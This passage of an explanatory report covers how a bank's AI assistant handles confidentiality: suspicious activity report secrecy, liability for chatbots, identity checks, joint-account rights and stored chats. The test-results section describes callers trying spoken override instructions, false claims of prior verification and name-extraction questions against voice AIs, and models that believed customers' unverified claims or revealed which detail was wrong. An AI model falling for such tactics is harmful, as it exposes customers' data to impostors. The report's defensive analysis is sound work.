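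Under the ban, a daughter could break the law by pretending to be her father, even if she only wants to pay his gas bill and has no other way to pass the identity check. A bank that lets honest callers register as delegates protects them as well as the account holder.

Congress passed the ban in 1999, long before banks had AI assistants. Someone who lies only to a program has not lied to an officer or an employee, and it is arguable whether the program is an "agent". Courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly, which would help the liar. A prosecutor could reply that a bank makes a program its agent by letting it answer customers on the bank's behalf. The ban exempts a bank testing its own security, so its staff can pose as customers to find out what its AI discloses.

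### Secrecy about suspicious activity reports

The law sometimes requires a bank to keep information even from the account's owner. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a US bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more to the Treasury if it suspects, for example, that the money comes from crime. Neither the bank nor its directors, officers, employees or agents may disclose the report or any information that would reveal that it exists. If the bank receives a subpoena for a report, it must refuse to produce it and notify the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports. FinCEN's *Advisory FIN-2012-A002* (2012) includes contractors in the ban, so the ban probably covers an outside company that runs a bank's AI.

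For customers, the result can be a frozen payment that nobody will explain. Banks and others asked regulators how much they could tell such a customer. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, clarifies the existing law. The secrecy covers the report but not the underlying facts, so a bank may discuss a transaction's date, amount and parties, even if a well-informed customer could guess from them that the bank had filed a report.

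Suppose the bank has held a $9,000 transfer from Anna and Ben's joint account, and Anna asks the AI why. The table applies the joint statement to some replies the AI could give.

| Possible reply | May the AI give it? |
|---|---|
| The bank has held the transfer because it suspects fraud | Usually yes |
| What was the payment for, and where did the money come from? | Usually yes |
| The bank has decided to close the account | Usually yes |
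| The bank has reported the transfer to the authorities | No |
| The bank would tell her more, but a report prevents it | No, because this reveals the report |
| The bank has not filed a report | Best avoided, even if true |

The last reply is risky because if the AI denied that a report existed whenever there was none, customers could treat a refusal to comment as confirmation. It should give the same reply in both cases, for example that it cannot discuss whether the bank makes such reports about any customer. It doesn't need to invent a technical fault, since the law allows it to mention suspected fraud.

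The bank can prevent most leaks by giving the model no tool that searches suspicious activity reports. The model could still infer from a staff note or a sudden account restriction that a customer is under investigation, so its instructions should forbid speculation about investigations. FinCEN abbreviates "suspicious activity report" to SAR, and the ICO uses the same abbreviation for a subject access request. An AI that searched an international bank's internal documents for "SAR" could therefore find the procedure for giving customers their data instead of the one for keeping a report secret.

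In the UK, the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* makes "tipping off" a crime. It is an offence to disclose that someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if the person disclosing it learned this through a regulated business such as a bank and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The Court of Appeal's *R v William Osmond* (2026), an appeal by a solicitor convicted of telling a client about a Serious Fraud Office inquiry, sets out how far the offence reaches. The listener need not be a suspect, so telling Anna about an inquiry into Ben could be enough. Prosecutors must show that the disclosure was likely, at the time, to harm the investigation, but not that it did.

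The speaker commits no offence, however, if they neither know nor suspect that the disclosure is likely to prejudice the investigation. This condition is awkward to apply to an AI, which is not a legal person. If a chatbot revealed an inquiry by accident, prosecutors might struggle to find anyone at the bank who had the required knowledge or suspicion. The US rule forbids the disclosure whether or not it is likely to harm an investigation.

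### Who answers for what the AI tells people

The best-known ruling on a firm's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, and the airline refused him the reduction.

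Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

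The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called its analysis rather superficial. The case also concerned a false statement on which a customer relied, so it fits wrongful withholding better than wrongful disclosure. If an AI wrongly tells a joint holder that she has no right to the balance, and she misses a mortgage payment as a result, she could make a claim much like Moffatt's.

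For wrongful disclosure, *Tournier* is the stronger authority. The bank itself promises secrecy, so it breaks that promise whether a branch manager or a program discloses the information. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly warned in its report on chatbots that firms may be liable when a chatbot fails to comply with consumer finance law. FinCEN's 2026 statement also contains no exception for automated replies.

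Firms may try to limit their liability through their terms. Revolut's notice provides its assistants' answers "as is" and advises customers to double-check critical information. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't decide whether such a term would work. Air Canada also relied on its contract, but the defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant pages. A disclaimer is also poorly suited to wrongful disclosures, because Anna can double-check a balance the AI gives her but can't check or take back what it has already told Ben.

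## Checking who is asking before account data is released

The rules on disclosure all depend on who is asking, so the AI has to establish that before it discusses an account.

### From the claim to the first answer

Verification starts when someone claims an identity, for example by typing that she is Anna and asking for her balance. The bank uses the claim to find Anna's record, but the claim proves nothing, so the bank asks for further details and compares them with that record. If they match, the bank logs the result and the AI may use the account. If they don't, the AI may not reveal anything about the account, including whether it exists.

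Many questions need no check. Shi and colleagues instruct the AI at their fictional Rho-Bank to verify people only when it has to look up or change their information.

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller procedure to Riley, a voice AI on a fictional bank's card line. The caller first gives the last four digits of a card, so that Riley can find the account, and then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. Riley may look at the record to compare the answers. Until the answers match, Riley must read nothing back, "not a card's status, not a name on file, nothing". If they don't match, Riley shares nothing, changes nothing and refers the caller to a published phone number.

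The wording of a refusal affects how easily an impostor can guess the right details. Suppose he has ten candidates for Anna's phone number and ten for her postcode. He may need 100 attempts to find the right pair if the AI tells him only that the details don't match, but at most ten if it tells him which details are wrong. With a limit of three attempts, telling him which details are wrong raises his chance of getting in from 3% to 9%.

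A refusal can also reveal that someone is a customer. If the AI replies "we have no customer of that name" when Anna has no account, and "those details don't match" when she has one but Ben gives the wrong details, Ben can find out whether she banks there even if she never told him. The AI should give the same reply in both cases, for example that it could not verify the person with the details given.

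### Why relatives pass knowledge questions

Rho-Bank accepts any two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number and address), so an impostor needs only the two that are easiest to find. Anna may put her email address and phone number at the bottom of every message she sends, which would let anyone she writes to pass the check. Her husband could give all four details. After a divorce she can change her phone number and email address but not her date of birth, and if they have children he will probably know her new address too, so he could still pass.

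Harder security questions help less than one might expect, because family members know a customer's first school, mother's maiden name and dog's name. The amount of a recent payment changes often, but the other holder of a joint account can look it up.

The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, which handles complaints against financial firms, dealt with an impostor of this kind in *Ex-partner obtains bank statements fraudulently leading to legal action*. A Mr F had opened a savings account for his child, and his estranged partner learned of it when he disclosed his finances during maintenance proceedings. She went to a branch and asked for the statements. The staff saw that she was not a signatory and told her that Mr F would have to make the request. She said he was standing outside, left, and came back with another man, who posed as Mr F and gave his date of birth and postcode. The staff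 gave the man the statements.

She then sued Mr F for what she believed was her share of the money. He won, but had to pay significant legal costs. The ombudsman's case handler found that the bank had not followed its own procedures, which would have exposed the impostor. The bank had to refund Mr F's legal costs and pay him £1,700 for stress and inconvenience.

The staff correctly decided that the woman was not entitled to the statements, but a weak identity check undid that decision within minutes. They could at least see the man, and could have asked him for photo identification. An AI in a text chat would have had only the date of birth and the postcode. If the second request had come in a new conversation, the AI might have had no record of the first.

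### Checks that a relative is less likely to pass

A bank can ask for something the customer has, such as a phone or a card, or check a physical feature such as a face. Each of these is harder for a relative to supply than a date of birth, but most are less reliable when the relative lives with the customer.

| Check | Why a relative is less likely to pass | How it can fail at home |
|---|---|---|
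| Password or PIN | Only the customer should know it | Partners tell each other, or one watches the other type |
| One-time code by text message | The code goes to the customer's phone | The code appears on the locked screen, or the family shares the phone |
| Approval in the bank's app, or a passkey (a cryptographic key that a device can store) | It takes the device and the means to unlock it | A partner knows the passcode, or has added a fingerprint to the phone |
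| Card and PIN in a card reader | It takes the card as well as the PIN | The card is in a kitchen drawer, and both partners use it for shopping |
| Voice recognition | The bank compares the voice with a stored sample | Relatives can sound alike, and a relative has recordings from which software can clone a voice |
| Photo identification and a live picture | The face has to match the document | Siblings can look alike, and some customers have no current document |

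If Ben shares Anna's phone and knows her passcode, he can supply both a code sent by text message and an approval in the app, so asking for both may add no protection over asking for one. The bank gets more protection by combining the phone with a PIN that the phone doesn't store. It could also let customers tell it privately that someone else uses their phone, and then stop treating that phone as proof of identity. Neither measure helps a customer whose partner stands beside her and makes her log in.

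Stricter checks also shut out some people who are entitled to the information. An 85-year-old man without a smartphone can't approve a request in an app, and if the bank gives him no other way to prove his identity, it wrongfully withholds his own balance from him. Banks therefore keep easier checks available that impostors also look for.

### The Permanent TSB decision

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Permanent TSB plc* (30 April 2026) concerns a bank whose customers could have their mobile number changed by phone. Customers confirmed online payments through an app or a text message. They could also ring the bank's contact centre, Open24, where staff could change the number that received those texts.

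In April and May 2022, impostors rang Open24 posing as three customers, having obtained some of their details through intercepted post and fraudulent text messages. The regulator gives name, address, email address and mobile number as examples of the details such callers hold. The impostors may all have been strangers, but most relatives also know these details.

The first customer clicked on a link in a text message that appeared to come from his mobile provider, and told the bank the same day. The bank cancelled the online access and debit card for the account he owned alone, but did not restrict his joint account. That day an impostor persuaded one member of staff to change the customer's mobile number. Another read out the customer's email address, even though the caller had failed the security questions. The customer discovered the problem eight days later, when he couldn't make payments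 from the joint account because he wasn't receiving the confirmation messages.

In the second case, an impostor rang on three consecutive days. Staff repeatedly skipped the security procedure and disclosed the customer's details, and on the third day one of them changed her phone number. The bank's fraud system flagged a payment that day, so the bank contacted the new number and reached the impostor, who said the payment was genuine. The customer lost about €34,000. The third customer lost about €10,000 after five members of staff failed to follow the procedure on at least five calls. The bank refunded both customers, but each waited a month or more.

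When staff changed a number, the bank texted the customer, asking them to contact it if they had not requested the change, and treated silence as agreement. Two of the three customers had no record of the text, although the bank's records showed that it had been sent. The third received it but did not contact the bank at the time. In a shared household, someone else could pick up the phone first and delete such a message.

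The bank traced 51 calls to the impostor in the second and third cases. Staff had little chance of noticing the pattern because the bank set no limit on wrong answers, kept no log of failed attempts, and had no procedure for alerting a manager. An impostor who failed with one employee could call back and try another.

The Data Protection Commission found that Permanent TSB had assessed the risk correctly but had not protected its customers well enough against it. The bank's software let staff change a phone number without completing the security check. The regulator suggested enforcing the check in software, logging failed attempts, and warning staff when an account had recently had several. It described the contact centre as "a less secure backdoor in to otherwise secure accounts". It also found that fixed personal questions should not be a bank's only way of identifying someone, because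 the answers are too easy to discover. Permanent TSB's staff had accepted partial answers.

New staff also had only two weeks of training and one simulated call to pass, which the regulator considered too little for people who could alter accounts by hand. The staff involved in the breaches were new. In 2020, the bank had identified calls from South African numbers as a factor in some wrongful disclosures and added steps to its induction, but it dropped those steps before the 2022 breaches.

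Call monitoring did not show the bank what was happening either. The bank reviewed two to five calls per staff member each month. It checked 25% of the calls in which a customer changed a mobile number, but mostly to confirm that staff had typed the number correctly. It reviewed only one of those calls a day in full, including whether the caller had passed the security check. The regulator accepted that the bank might not be able to monitor every such call. But the bank should have reacted when two warning signs appeared together, such as a change of number and a call from a place it already knew to be a risk.

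The bank also missed the 72-hour limit for reporting the breaches. It notified the regulator between 18 and 48 days after first learning of each fraud. Its fraud investigators had not promptly told the data protection team. In the first case, that team found out only because the customer complained.

The Data Protection Commission reprimanded Permanent TSB and fined it €277,500: €250,000 for inadequate security and €27,500 for late notification. The total is about 0.04% of the group's 2024 income. The draft decision had proposed up to €385,000, but the regulator reduced the amount because the bank acknowledged its flaws and quickly made improvements. The bank had argued that such attacks were unavoidable and that the impostors already held customers' data. The regulator replied that the attacks were entirely predictable. It also said that a breach does not in itself break the law, which requires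 security appropriate to the risk.

A bank that blamed its AI model for disclosing information to an impostor could expect much the same reply. Replacing the staff with an AI would partly solve the monitoring problem, since software can search every transcript. But a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it would treat each of the 51 calls as the first unless another program kept count.

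### Putting the lock in software

At Rho-Bank and on Riley's card line, the model has written instructions to verify people's identities before releasing account data, but it fetches the record and compares the answers itself. When it refuses an impostor, the customer's real address may already be in the text it is working from. The only safeguard against revealing that address is that the model follows its instructions.

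A software gate, such as the one on the utility line in *VAmoS Part Deux*, gives the comparison to a separate program, so the model never sees the record of someone who fails. A bank's gate could handle each request for account data like this:

1. The gate looks for a successful check in the current conversation. If it finds none, it returns nothing from the record.
2. It takes the person's identity from that check and ignores any customer number the model supplies.
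3. It looks up which accounts that person may use and refuses requests for any others.
4. For a risky request, such as a new phone number, it demands a stronger check, whatever the caller has told the model.
5. It records the request and the result in a log that the model cannot alter.

Permanent TSB's staff could skip the check because nothing in the system resembled the first and fourth steps.

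A gate still depends on how it compares the answers with the record. Speech recognition often misspells names, so the utility line accepted names that sounded alike. Of the 4,200 calls in the test, 1,027 passed the check only because of this. The method would treat Marie and Maria as the same name, which is a problem if they are mother and daughter at one address. It also requires the first letter to match, so it rejects "Kamila" when the record has "Camila", and a genuine customer may fail the check.

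The limit on attempts involves a similar trade-off. If the bank counts failures only within one call, an impostor can hang up and start again, as the one at Permanent TSB did. If it counts them across all calls to an account, an angry former partner can lock the customer out by failing three times on purpose. The bank could count across calls but lock only the channel where the attempts failed, so that the customer can still get in through the app or at a branch.

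### How AI systems did in tests

*VAmoS Bench* tested 11 voice systems on 100 scenarios three times each, for a total of 3,300 calls. The systems handled 63.1% of the calls correctly. A language model graded each call using the conversation and the record of the AI's tool use. The table gives the results for seven scenarios in which callers tried to get past the check or learn something from it.

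| What the scenario tested | Calls handled correctly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| An attempt to use a branch manager to get round the check | 33 |
| Pressure involving a bank employee | 32 |
| Spoken instructions meant to override the AI's own | 32 |
| A claim to have passed the check already | 29 |
| Questions about which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Repeated failed checks | 11 |
| Questions designed to extract a name or address | 11 |

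The systems were very good at refusing to act for an unverified caller but poor at keeping the record confidential while they refused. As Meyer and colleagues point out, an AI that declines a request may still tell the caller which answer was wrong. This helps a former partner more than a stranger, because he already knows most of the details. If the AI tells him that only the phone number is wrong, he learns that the account holder has changed it.

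These results come from a few calls per scenario, and there were no human judgments to check the grader's verdicts against. A dropped call also counted as a failure, so not every failure was a leak. Six of the 11 systems ran on the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and stronger models might do better.

*VAmoS Part Deux* tested 14 voice systems behind the software gate, and they respected it on 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict. That is much higher than the confidentiality scores above, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because the utility line's callers were asking about their own bills rather than trying to gain unauthorized access. An AI that never verified anyone could also pass if it disclosed nothing and used no account tool.

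Even with the gate, the systems made the required account changes on only 54.8% of calls, and the best system completed 44.7% of its calls in full. A bank that measured only leaks would rate an AI highly even if it failed to help about half its customers.

In text-based tests, Shi and colleagues report that the best model completed 25.52% of the banking tasks. No model succeeded on all four attempts for more than 13.40% of the tasks. When the researchers gave the models the documents they needed, the best score rose to 39.69%. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do considerably better.

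Those scores are weak evidence about confidentiality, because an AI passes a task if the bank's database ends in the right state. An AI that read out a customer's address before verifying them could still pass. About 4% of the failures happened because the models believed what customers told them without checking. In one task, the customer said that the bank had approved all the disputes, and many models applied the credits even though the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review. A model that accepts such a claim might also believe a customer who says his wife has given permission to share her information with him.

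### What a gate cannot settle

An identity check confirms that someone supplied the right evidence at one moment. It doesn't show whether Ben was holding Anna's phone, or who is speaking a minute later. *VAmoS Part Deux* reports that systems completed 38.7% of calls in a quiet room but 8.6% with a television on, and that some answered the broadcast as if it were the caller. A system might likewise answer a relative who speaks up after the customer has passed the check.

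An access check works only for people the bank has registered. If a daughter has power of attorney for her father, the bank has to give her her own credentials and link them to his account, with the limits of her authority. Credentials for a customer's AI agent raise further problems.

The last gap is that the gate doesn't control what the AI tells one joint account holder about the other. If Ben proves his identity and asks for last week's payments, the gate correctly returns the joint account's records, including Anna's payment to the clinic, and the AI must then decide what to tell him about her.

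## What one joint account holder may learn about the other

The AI may normally tell Ben about Anna's payment to the clinic, because each holder of a joint account may see the whole account, including the balance, the statements, and every payment in or out, whoever made it. If Ben asks who took out £900 on Friday, the AI may tell him that Anna's card was used. But his right covers only the account, and a bank's records don't always separate account information from other information about Anna.

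### Why each holder may see everything

The rule exists partly because Anna and Ben both own the money. If the account is overdrawn, the bank can usually ask either of them to repay the whole debt. If Ben couldn't see Anna's payments, he could owe thousands of pounds without knowing it.

It also follows from the signing instructions, which tell the bank who may operate the account. Under the common "either to sign" instruction, Anna and Ben can each make payments alone. In the US, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *A joint checking account owner took all the money out*, either holder can in most circumstances withdraw money from the account and close it. If Ben can empty the account, refusing to tell him what is in it does very little to protect Anna.

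If Ben and Anna's account requires both of them to sign, the AI should still tell Ben the balance, because he co-owns the money and can't sensibly approve a payment without seeing the account. He has a weaker claim to have the bank send the statements to somebody else, because he can't run the account without Anna. The AI should check the signing instructions before it passes joint account data to an outsider.

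The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Disclosure of account statements by a bank to the representative* concerns two relatives who held a joint account. Solicitors acting for one of them asked the bank for copies of the statements. The bank sent the copies, and the other relative complained.

The regulator first considered whether the disclosure fitted the bank's purpose in obtaining the complainant's data. That purpose was to administer the joint account, including making payments and preparing statements. The bank's terms and the signing instructions let either holder do this without the other's consent, so sending statements to one holder's solicitors was compatible with that purpose.

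The bank also needed a lawful basis, and the regulator accepted legitimate interests. The solicitors wanted the statements to audit their own client's finances, and the client could have run the account alone. Nothing the bank knew therefore gave it reason to suspect that the disclosure would unfairly harm the complainant's rights, and it didn't need the complainant's consent. It would have had reason to hesitate if its records had contained a warning that one relative was threatening the other.

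The last question was whether the bank had done enough to check that the solicitors acted for its customer. Its policy was to accept a solicitor's written confirmation on headed paper, without further proof. The regulator approved, because solicitors are officers of the court and belong to a regulated profession.

That argument is reasonable for real solicitors, but anyone can make a convincing letterhead and upload it to a chat, so an AI shouldn't release statements to whoever uploaded the letter. It could pass the letter to staff, who can look up the firm in the public register of solicitors and reply to the address listed there.

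### Where the right to see stops

The clearest limit applies to accounts that Anna owns alone. If the joint statement shows that she moved £200 to another account in her name, Ben is allowed to see that entry. The AI may not tell him that account's balance or whether she has a third account.

Contact details belong to each account holder individually, even when the bank files them under the joint account. If Anna has moved out and Ben asks the AI which address it has "for us", the AI should give only his. The bank also has to keep her new address off any joint statement he can open.

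A case study from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about financial firms, shows how contact details can leak. In *A consumer complains after their bank incorrectly sent statements*, a customer called Alex had shared an account with an abusive ex-partner. The bank made it a sole account but kept the ex-partner's address for correspondence. Alex then received harassing calls, texts and emails, and had to change address, phone number and email address. An AI that saw only Alex's name on the account would have had no sign that the address was wrong. To catch the error, the bank's software would have to flag every address that predates a change of ownership.

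Credit data is harder to separate. In the UK, opening a joint account usually links the two holders' credit files, so a lender considering an application from Ben may look at Anna's history too, but the link doesn't entitle Ben to see her history. If the bank refuses the couple a larger overdraft because Anna has missed payments on her own card, and Ben asks the AI why, it can tell him that the bank checked both applicants' credit records and that each of them can ask a credit reference agency for their own. If Ben knows that his record is clean, he will probably guess that Anna's was the reason. The bank can't prevent that without lying to him, but the AI needn't confirm his guess or mention the card.

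Anna's dealings with the bank are also private, including her questions, her complaints, and when and where she logged in, but Ben may be entitled to know what they change on the joint account. If she cancels the standing order for the rent, the AI may tell him that it has stopped, because the rent comes out of his money too. If she only asks how to cancel it, the account hasn't changed, so the AI has nothing to tell him. If he asks whether his wife has been in touch, the AI should reply, whether or not she has, that it doesn't discuss other people's contact with the bank.

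A joint holder's right to see account information also has a start and an end. Suppose Anna had the account for six years before she added Ben. He needs the balance on the day he joined, particularly if the account was overdrawn, but he owned none of the money before then. Unless the bank's terms provide otherwise, the sensible default is to show him earlier statements only if Anna agrees. She may not have realised that adding him could make six years of her spending visible in his app.

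If Ben later leaves the account, he may still need statements from his years as a holder, for a tax return or a divorce, but he has no claim to later ones. A bank can easily send too much by mistake. In *Data protection breach Compensation*, a consumer forum post that is impossible to check, yetibrother says his ex-wife asked for statements from an account she had left more than two years earlier, and the bank sent her everything up to the day of her request. The statements showed his new partner, his new address, where he shopped and which gym he used.

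The bank can record when each holder joined and left the account, and the software gate can return only the entries between those dates. A language model shouldn't have to work out the dates during a conversation.

### Three complaints decided by the UK ombudsman

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5053131*, Mr S asked HSBC in March 2024 for information about his sole account and his joint account. HSBC's records indicated that it had sent everything in one envelope, so the other joint holder could see the details of his sole account. Mr S complained that he then felt pressured to move £20,000 from the sole account to the joint one.

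HSBC accepted that it had breached its duty of confidentiality and paid Mr S £250. The ombudsman would not assume that the joint holder already knew about the sole account or how much was in it, and called the disclosure a "serious breach of confidentiality". He still thought £250 was enough. Mr S had not explained why he had to move the money, and the ombudsman considered that moving it was Mr S's own choice.

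Mr S was entitled to everything he asked for, so an identity check would not have prevented this mistake. To avoid it, an AI would have had to notice who else could read the reply. A chat assistant could make the same error by answering a question about both accounts and then saving the conversation to an inbox that both holders can open. It should send each account's information separately, to a place that only that account's holders can see.

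The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5877055* (2025) concerns a woman who was separated from her husband but still shared an HSBC account with him. She suspected financial abuse and, in April 2025, asked for old joint statements. HSBC sent them to the former marital home, where her husband still lived, instead of the address she had given. He was worried that a stranger had ordered them and texted to ask whether she had, so she had to admit it.

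The ombudsman found no data breach, because the husband was entitled to get the joint statements at any time. She accepted that he might have learned from the parcel that X was investigating their finances. But she thought that people going through a divorce should expect this, and she found no evidence that the mistake had harmed X's legal case. She considered a total of £500 fair compensation for the distress.

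The finding about the statements is hard to fault, but the husband also learned from the parcel that X had asked for them, which no entry on the account would have shown him. X said that his behaviour then changed and that she feared for her safety. She said she had already told HSBC about the financial abuse. An AI that checked only whether the husband was allowed to see the statements would have found no problem. It would also have needed to notice that the delivery address she gave differed from the one on file, and that sending the statements to the old address would reveal her request to him. It could then have read the new address back to her before sending anything, or offered her a download through her own login.

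The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4097210* concerns a court order that solicitors for Ms P's ex-husband sent to the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in January 2022. The order required statements for any account that had previously been in joint names, but it mistakenly gave the sort code and account number of an account that Ms P had only ever held alone. RBS relied on those details and sent the solicitors statements for her sole account. Ms P said that this made her divorce proceedings harder and affected her mental health.

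RBS had paid her £400. The ombudsman thought the bank should have clarified the request before sending anything, and raised the total to £750. To avoid the error, an AI would need to compare the order's description of the account with the ownership history of the account number it gave. A tool that takes an account number and returns statements would repeat RBS's mistake. Since a court order should go to the bank's legal team anyway, the AI would help most by telling them that the description and the number don't match.

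### Australia's rules for sharing joint account data

Australia has turned one part of the problem into an explicit procedure. Its Consumer Data Right lets customers tell their bank to send account data to an accredited company, such as the maker of a budgeting app. The Consumer Data Right's *Joint account implementation guide* (2025), produced by the country's competition regulator, explains what a bank must do when the data comes from a joint account. Three settings are possible:

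- **Pre-approval:** either holder can share the data alone. This is the default.
- **Co-approval:** all holders must approve before the bank shares anything. Banks may choose whether to offer this.
- **Non-disclosure:** the bank shares nothing from the account.

Applied to Anna and Ben, the procedure runs roughly like this:

```
Ben asks the bank to share the joint account's data with company C.

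1. If either holder is under 18, or has no account at the bank
   that is open and accessible online, refuse.
2. If the setting is non-disclosure, refuse.
3. If the setting is co-approval, ask Anna.
   If she refuses or doesn't answer in time, refuse.
4. If the setting is pre-approval, treat Anna as having approved.
5. Share the data, notify Anna, and list the sharing
   on both holders' dashboards.
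6. Stop if Ben withdraws his authorisation, if Anna withdraws
   her approval, if either of them chooses non-disclosure,
   or if the authorisation expires.
```

A dashboard is a page in the online bank that lists which companies receive the data, what they get and when the sharing ends. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2022) illustrates the default with a couple called Bob and Erin. Erin authorises their bank to send joint account data to a savings company, and the bank sends it and then notifies Bob. Secondary users registered by the account holders can also start sharing. A bank may depart from the procedure if it considers this necessary to prevent harm or abuse.

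Either holder can make the data-sharing setting stricter alone, but loosening it requires everyone's agreement. In one of the guide's scenarios, Perry chooses non-disclosure by accident, and the bank stops sharing data from the account he holds with Candice. When he notices, he can only propose changing it back, and sharing doesn't resume until she accepts. This is sensible because the couple can restart sharing that one of them blocked by mistake, but they can't easily recover data that a company already has.

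Anna can also stop one arrangement without stopping the others. If she withdraws her approval for Ben's budgeting app, the bank stops sending it joint account data but may continue to send data from his own savings account. The rules let Ben share her customer data, which includes her personal information, only if he acts for her under a power of attorney. If she shares her own customer data, the bank must not show that on his dashboard.

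The bank must notify the other holders when someone gives, changes or withdraws an authorisation, and when one expires. It must also warn the person giving, changing or withdrawing it that the others will be notified. An AI should give the same warning. If Anna asks it to connect an app that helps people plan a separation, it should tell her, before she confirms, that Ben will receive a message naming the company.

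### The dispute over the default

Before pre-approval became the default, a bank could share joint account data only after both holders had switched sharing on. The Australian Treasury's *'Opt-out' joint account data sharing model* (2021) explains why the government reconsidered. If Ben tried to connect an app and Anna had never opted in, the process stalled. Companies complained that customers gave up, and that this discouraged companies from offering services at all. An amendment in December 2020 let Ben opt in on the spot and had the bank prompt Anna to do the same, but the feedback was that this probably wouldn't be enough.

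The Treasury also asked what to do about accounts that need several signatures for a payment. Data sharing could follow the signing instructions, so that an account needing two signatures for a payment would need two approvals to share data. For these accounts only, the bank could require both holders to opt in. Or one holder could still share alone, on the view that permission to share data is different from permission to spend money. The current guide makes pre-approval the default for joint accounts generally, which amounts to letting one holder share alone. This departs from the reasoning in the Irish case, which relied heavily on the signing instructions.

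Consumer advocates opposed the change. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Submission to Consumer Data Right rules amendments (version 3) exposure draft* (2021) argued that letting one holder decide for both violates the principle of consent. A controlling partner could share the data while the other person only received a notification. The centre, a Melbourne research group, also objected that the Treasury had produced no figures showing that too little sharing was a problem, or that opting in was the cause. It asked for a return to the old rule. Four other groups jointly opposed the change, according to PIAC's *Submission to the Consumer Data Right rules amendments (version 3)*.

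The law firm Maddocks, which the government had commissioned to do a privacy assessment, suggested a compromise in which the bank would notify Anna of Ben's request, give her a reasonable time to object before sharing anything, and treat silence as approval. The Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right Privacy Impact Assessment Agency Response* (2021) rejected this as technically complex and a source of "undue friction". It also rejected a campaign to tell joint holders about the new default, on the grounds that this would confuse them. Its main defence was that people already share joint account data outside the scheme, where the other holder has less control and may never find out.

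The Consumer Policy Research Centre had already answered that defence by arguing that a government-backed scheme should meet a higher standard than existing practice. On notification, this is the better argument, because customers can turn notifications off. A partner who controls Anna's phone could turn hers off, and she would then have to find the sharing on her dashboard herself.

No single default suits every case of domestic abuse. The Treasury's draft presented pre-approval partly as a help to victims, because a woman leaving a violent husband could share her joint account statements without his permission. Pre-approval also lets him share them without her permission. Maddocks's proposed waiting period would protect her when he tries to share the statements, but when she tries, it would give him advance notice and a chance to block her.

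The government made the new rules in September 2021. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2022) records that the start of the joint account obligations was delayed from July to October 2022 for banks outside the largest group.

The Australian settings apply only to data the bank sends to an accredited company, so they don't limit what Ben may read in his own app. If he asks the bank's AI for last month's joint payments, it can answer him under the ordinary rule. If he asks it to send those payments to a budgeting company, it must check the setting. It shouldn't assume Anna approves just because he could have downloaded the statement and sent it himself.

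### Stored conversations with the AI

When a bank uses an AI, every question a customer types can remain on file, a kind of record that older joint accounts didn't have. While account entries show what Anna did with the money, her questions may show what she is thinking of doing, for example if she asks how to take her name off a joint account or whether her salary would cover the rent on a one-bedroom flat.

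The closest evidence comes from people who share a chatbot subscription. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts on services such as ChatGPT and Claude, and interviewed 36 people. People most often shared with family members. These services are designed for one user per account, so anyone who logs in can usually see everyone's conversations.

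When the researchers asked about the unwritten rules of sharing, 63% of the coded answers were about privacy, such as not reading other people's chats. Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted reading others' chats. Some were curious, some wanted to learn how others wrote their questions, and some clicked by accident. One mother found what her son had written about his feelings after a scolding, and wished she had not read it. One man asked the chatbot whether his girlfriend was at fault in an argument, and then had to explain the question to her.

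The sharers often disagreed about what the rule was. In one married couple, one spouse thought it was fine to look at the other's chats, while the other insisted on privacy even between spouses. A bank therefore can't assume that joint account holders have agreed to share their conversations.

People who expected others to look at their chatbot conversations wrote more formally, avoided personal subjects, deleted conversations, or opened a separate free account for private questions. At a bank, such caution could keep a customer from asking the question she most needs answered. For example, a woman who thinks her husband can read the chat is unlikely to ask how to stop him from taking her wages.

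Song and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, relied on self-reports, and mostly reached ChatGPT users in one country. None of the accounts was a bank account, and joint holders usually have separate logins, so they would probably see less of each other's chats than people who share a password. Despite these limits, the finding that people look when they can is believable, because the interviewees had reason to understate how much they looked.

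Song and colleagues propose that a conversation's author should decide who can see it. A group could choose a more open default, but an author's lock would override it, and nobody could make a locked conversation visible to more people without the author's consent. They have not tested the design with users. They also suggest showing the group a summary of each conversation by default. This would be a mistake at a bank, because Ben would learn nearly as much from seeing "Removing a joint holder" in a list of recent chats as from reading the conversation.

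At a bank, the stricter version of this rule is easy to justify, because joint ownership gives Ben a right to see the account's entries, and Anna's questions to the AI are not entries. The bank should file each conversation under the person it verified, not under the account number, and show it only in that person's login. This matters especially if the AI can search earlier conversations to save customers from repeating themselves. If it searched by account number, it might ask Ben whether he still wants to close the joint account, when only Anna had asked about closing it.

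Separate filing doesn't help if Ben picks up Anna's unlocked phone. The bank could let her hide a conversation from her own app while keeping a copy that only authorised staff can open. It needs that copy to investigate complaints and to check what its AI tells people, so the AI shouldn't tell her that hiding the conversation has erased it.

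## People and AI agents acting for a customer

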